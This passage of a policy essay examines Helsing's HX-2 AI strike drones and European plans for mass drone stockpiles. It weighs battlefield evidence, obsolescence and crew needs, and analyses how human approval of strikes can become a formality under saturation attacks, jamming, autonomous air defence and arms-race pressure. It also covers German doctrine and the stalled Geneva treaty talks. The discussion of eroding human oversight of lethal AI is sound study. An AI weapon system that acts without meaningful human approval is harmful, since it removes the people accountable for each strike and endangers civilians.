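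An industry source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, that Ukrainian units had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025 and that demand was rising in areas where drones that rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, don't work. The source spoke of "our end-users", so is probably involved in selling the drone. Helsing also told Rozouvan that the HX-2 had hit every target, including moving ones, in three weeks of European tests in Portugal while jamming completely blocked satellite navigation. This is directly relevant to the onboard guidance that was missing in 2025, but Russian jammers do more than block satellite navigation.

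Germany's own trials are unfinished, but they are the best independent check so far. In November the HX-2 passed live-warhead tests that required it to hit set targets reliably and detonate its warhead properly, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). The evidence that the HX-2 works is now much stronger than it was in January, but the favourable combat figures still come from Helsing and others with an interest in its success.

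### Would working drones be enough?

Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues that drones have produced a stalemate in Ukraine rather than victory. A stalemate might be enough for Reil's purpose, since an invader who gets stuck has failed. But by the time the war in Ukraine reached a stalemate, Russia already held about a fifth of the country. If Russia seized an Estonian border town in two days, its own drones would inflict heavy losses on NATO forces trying to take the town back. Ukraine's enormous drone production has not persuaded Russia to stop attacking either. However, Ukraine built most of its drones after the invasion, so the war doesn't show whether having them earlier would have prevented the attack.

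Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that a stockpile of drones becomes obsolete within a year. This is a serious problem for Reil's 100,000 drones, because a single factory would still be building them more than seven years after the first had become obsolete. Matlack and colleagues write that in Ukraine each cycle of problem and solution often takes only weeks.

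Helsing's emphasis on software partly addresses the problem of stored drones going out of date. An update can enable a stored drone to recognise a new decoy or navigate in a new way, and it could probably have fixed the touch control that Ukrainian operators disliked. It can't repair a catapult, add a night camera or give a drone more range, and it may not help if Russia starts jamming the only frequencies the drone's radio can use. The German contracts include innovation clauses meant to keep the drones up to date for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). If the hardware had to change every year, Europe would need more than eight factories, each making 1,000 drones a month, to keep 100,000 current. A smaller stock with spare factory capacity would be cheaper, but the stock would still have to be large enough for the first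 weeks of a war, because one factory at that rate adds only 2,000 drones in two months.

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, has pointed out that relying on software also creates a danger, because AI that fails in the field fails across the whole fleet. Suppose 50 drones each have a 70 percent chance of hitting and fail independently. At least 25 will almost certainly hit. If they instead share a flaw, so that all 50 hit in 70 percent of battles and none hit in the other 30 percent, the average is still 35 hits, but the risk of total failure is far higher. One update can also correct the whole fleet if somebody finds the fault in time. Buying several models, as Germany is doing with Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall, is a better safeguard, and the danger of a shared flaw is an argument against making all 100,000 drones HX-2s.

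Matlack and colleagues make a different objection, that governments pay too much attention to drones and too little to the people around them. They interviewed 12 people in Kyiv in 2024, including soldiers, instructors and officials, and concluded that the drones' results come from crews, drone schools, volunteers and engineers working together. They mainly studied FPV drones, which need skilled pilots. The HX-2 should need less skill because software does more of the flying, and Reil told 20VC that one operator would soon control several drones, possibly as early as 2025. But it still needs people. DW watched a technician and an electrician attach the wings to a single HX-2 near the front.

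Launching 200,000 drones in two months means launching about 3,300 a day, which would take more than 300 crews if each launched ten a day. Germany has hardly begun to train these crews. CPM Defence Network reports that the army hoped to start training with its first deliveries before the end of 2026, and that its brigade in Lithuania will be the first large unit to receive strike drones, from 2027.

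## Human control and the ethics of AI weapons

Reil told 20VC that swarms of autonomous drones are a worrying prospect, but he wants Europe to own large numbers of drones that can recognise a target and steer themselves into it. He argues that adversaries may not accept the limits democracies put on such weapons and could gain an advantage by taking shortcuts, so democracies need better technology to keep their limits without losing.

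Reil wants European sovereignty for ethical as well as industrial reasons. At the October 2025 conference, Resilience Media reported, he said Europe must be able to decide what "degree of autonomy" it is "prepared to accept". An army that buys a closed foreign system accepts its maker's decisions about what the software treats as a target and what the weapon does when it loses contact.

### Choosing customers

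Reil thinks a defence company should follow export law and also judge for itself which customers to sell to. Germany requires a government licence for weapons exports, so Helsing can only be stricter than the government about its customers.

When assessing countries, Helsing starts with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores them from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, how well government works, political participation and political culture. Reil told 20VC that countries near the top or bottom are easy to decide on. For those in the middle, Helsing also considers changes of government, membership of democratic alliances and the possible effect on democracies.

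Turkey, which is not Reil's own example, shows how these criteria can conflict. The 2024 index classed it as a "hybrid regime", the category for scores between 4 and 6. Turkey is also in NATO, so it would be bound to help defend Estonia. A change of government has looked harder since March 2025, when the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival. Strike drones could strengthen NATO against Russia, but Turkey could also use them against Kurdish forces in Syria, where its 2019 offensive led Germany to restrict arms exports. Export policy does not resolve the conflict either, because Germany dropped its objection to selling Turkey Eurofighter jets in 2025.

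A company would sell to Turkey if it gave the alliance more weight than the index, and refuse if it did the opposite. Helsing could also compromise by selling Turkey its underwater sensors but not its strike drones. Reil's criteria are a sensible list of things to discuss, but they don't specify how much each should count. Helsing evidently does not treat the index as a strict cut-off, since it supplies Ukraine, which was also a hybrid regime in 2024, with elections suspended under martial law.

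Reil's example of a difficult case was Israel, where international opinion moved from support to backlash as the war in Gaza went on. A sale that looks right when a company signs the contract can look wrong a year later, when the customer already has the drones. Helsing could stop sending software updates, which would soon make the drones less useful. But Reil doesn't want American suppliers to have this kind of power over Europe.

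Helsing holds ethics workshops where staff can argue about difficult decisions. Reil said they were well attended and helped people build an "ethics muscle". Employees don't have to agree with the outcome, but they should understand the reasons for it. One such decision he described was whether to develop software for strike drones, which Helsing later did.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Announced contracts show some of the countries Helsing sells to, but not the sales it turned down or the products its staff argued against. The workshops may well influence decisions, and a company that recruits from outside the arms industry has a practical reason to take its employees' objections seriously. But the evidence that the workshops have this influence comes from Reil. Helsing could make its screening easier to check by publishing how it weighs its criteria or naming a few countries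 it has refused.

### Where the human decides

In a Helsing strike, software on the drone detects an object, classifies it and proposes it as a target. A human operator reviews the proposal and approves or rejects it. If the operator approves, terminal guidance completes the flight. Scherf told Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* that Helsing was aiming for "autonomous mass", but "autonomous" does not necessarily rule out human approval of an attack.

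Calibre Defence writes that Helsing could let the AI decide whether to attack, but leaves the decision to humans for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand it. Simon Brünjes, Helsing's head of land operations, said much the same at the July 2025 press day, according to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025). He had seen targets near Ukrainian kindergartens and civilian traffic, and wanted a person to make the decision in such places.

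Brünjes also said that a drone that loses contact aborts its attack and returns to where it last had a connection, and that a human must then decide again. Calibre Defence, however, says the HX-2 can follow a target and hit it even if the link to the ground fails. Both accounts can be true if the abort rule stops applying once the drone has begun its final approach to an approved target. The timing matters a great deal because a drone flying at 200 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover 2 km, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside a tank. Under heavy jamming, an army will be tempted to let the drone continue alone from further away.

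### One operator, many drones

Reil's 2024 prediction that one operator would soon control several drones matched his company's plans. When it announced the HX-2, Helsing (2024) promised that its Altra software would let a single operator control a swarm. In September 2025 the company and Systematic, a Danish maker of military command software, agreed to combine their products. Rozouvan (2025) reported in *DSEI 2025* that their aim was "less operators and more drones".

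If Germany launched 3,300 drones a day and an operator spent a full minute approving each target, the approvals would take 55 hours of work, or only about seven people on eight-hour shifts. But saturation depends on many drones arriving at once. If 50 drones reached a Russian column together and their operators had two minutes to approve the targets, a single operator would have 2.4 seconds for each one, while ten operators would have 24 seconds. Human control therefore conflicts with the tactic that is supposed to make the drones effective, unless the army employs many more operators than the software needs.

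An operator could instead approve the whole column with one decision and let the software assign a drone to each vehicle. This seems reasonable for a line of tanks on an empty road, but if the column included an ambulance, its safety would depend on the software recognising it. The wider the approved group or area, the more the software chooses what is hit, even though a human has technically authorised every strike.

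Approval can also become a formality when people have too little time or trust the software too much. Kingston (2025), in an essay on drones and political power, cites Israel's Lavender system, which used data about people to identify as many as 37,000 targets in Gaza. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, though the Israeli military says its analysts examine targets independently. Lavender is an imperfect comparison, because a tank is much easier to recognise on a screen than a militant is in a database.

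Antoine Bordes, Helsing's chief scientist, told students at École Polytechnique that the decision to open fire must remain with humans, and that engineers could build interfaces requiring several military experts to validate it. This safeguard would make a careless approval less likely, but it would also require more people and more time, when Helsing is trying to reduce the number of operators.

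### Helsing's pledge and a war with Russia

Helsing's leaders have stated their pledge of human control in broad terms. When the company unveiled the HX-2, Scherf promised "full human control and oversight". He later said "We don't build autonomous killer machines" and "No machine decides", as quoted in osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Urges European‑Only NATO East Flank, Demands Faster EU Defense Procurement*.

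Brünjes was less categorical at the press day. After he explained why Helsing had decided against full autonomy, Resilience Media paraphrased him as saying that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question". He argued that if the enemy ignored these moral concerns, Europe might lose because it could not match the enemy's capabilities, and that it must not lose a war over them. He did not say that Helsing would remove human control.

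The exception is still large, because Reil wants 100,000 drones to deter a full-scale war with Russia, and that is the situation in which Brünjes thinks the rule might have to change. If deterrence failed, a promise that holds in Ukraine but not in that war would not cover most of the strikes for which Europe had stockpiled the drones.

Reil hopes that a technological lead would spare Europe this choice. Better cameras, navigation and target recognition could well make up for a short delay while an operator decides. A lead helps much less if the delay itself loses the battle, because better software doesn't make a person think faster. A few seconds should rarely matter in an attack on tanks that take hours to advance. They matter more in defence against incoming missiles, where the pressure to remove the human is strongest.

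Helsing has already entered that market with CONTRA, which it presented alongside its new interceptor missiles. hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) describes CONTRA as an autonomous air defence system against jet-powered attack drones and cruise missiles. Nobody is aboard those targets, so letting a machine fire at them is easier to defend than letting it attack soldiers, although it could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. If an operator switches such a system on but does not approve each shot, "no machine decides" no longer accurately describes everything Helsing sells.

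### Competition, speed and government control

Kingston argues that military competition will keep reducing human control. People react more slowly than machines and have physical needs, so an army that keeps them in every decision is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Each side can then give up some human control because it expects the other to, even if both would prefer to keep it. Reil describes the same pressure when he warns about enemies who take shortcuts, and a general in Moscow could use that warning to justify autonomous Russian weapons.

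*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier, probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. A Ukrainian drone maker gave the account and said AI had identified the targets within a selected area. The case complicates Reil's assumption that adversaries will be the ones to abandon limits. Ukraine was defending itself against invasion, and many people will find its choice understandable, but the case supports Kingston's point because a democratic country under enough pressure may drop the limit too.

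Speed is also dangerous because it gives leaders less time to stop a crisis from becoming a war. When Russian jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO pilots intercepted them without firing. An automated defence might have shot at them within seconds. At the press day, Helsing's founders presented speed as an advantage because a large drone attack can start quickly, while allied tanks may take days or weeks to arrive. That delay can also give diplomats time to negotiate.

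Helsing's own planning figures make this worry more serious, because the company expects that Russia might destroy 40 to 50 percent of Germany's stored drones in the first hours of a war. A commander who believed that would have a strong reason to launch before being certain that an invasion had begun. Spreading the drones over many hidden stores would reduce the pressure to launch early. Uncrewed weapons can also sometimes make restraint easier, since a government that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge.

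Helsing cannot settle these matters alone, because its customers decide how to use their weapons. In 2020 the German government wrote that a human must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reported that the armed forces' new AI concept states that human control is not the same as human interaction. The defence ministry gave two examples. A ship's defences could fight off missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves after a human had released the system, and a weapon could lay down suppressing fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. The ministry says the decision to use military force remains with humans, but it would not specify which steps of an attack require a human decision.

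European sovereignty makes a company's pledge even less binding, because a government that holds the source code, as Germany does for MissionOSBw, could loosen a limit without Helsing's consent. Reil wants governments to have this control, and there is a good argument for it in a democracy, where voters can remove a defence minister but not Helsing's founders. German policy will therefore matter more than Helsing's ethics in the long run.

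People who build these weapons usually reply that refusing to do so leaves the choice to others. Reil made this argument in his question about the Google engineers who would not work for the Pentagon. If Helsing stopped making strike drones, Germany could still buy them from Stark or Rheinmetall, and Russia would go on building its own. A company that stays can at least make human approval the default, so that an army has to remove it deliberately. This is a good reason for careful people to work on military AI. But the same argument would excuse almost any weapon that someone else was willing to build, so it can't show where the limit should be.

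### The Geneva talks

An international treaty could reduce the competitive pressure by binding both sides. Governments discussed one in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Seven of them, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

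The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that most others want. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text became weaker during the last night of talks. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the agreed wording supports the main point. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement".

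European governments had no common position on human control of weapons for Reil's sovereign systems to follow. Austria, Belgium and Ireland pushed for negotiations, but Eckert found that Germany had argued in Geneva that a human does not need permanent direct control over a weapon. For now, each government decides how much autonomy to allow within the existing laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians.

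Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. Governments did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which neither Russia nor the United States joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave that ban because they feared a Russian attack.
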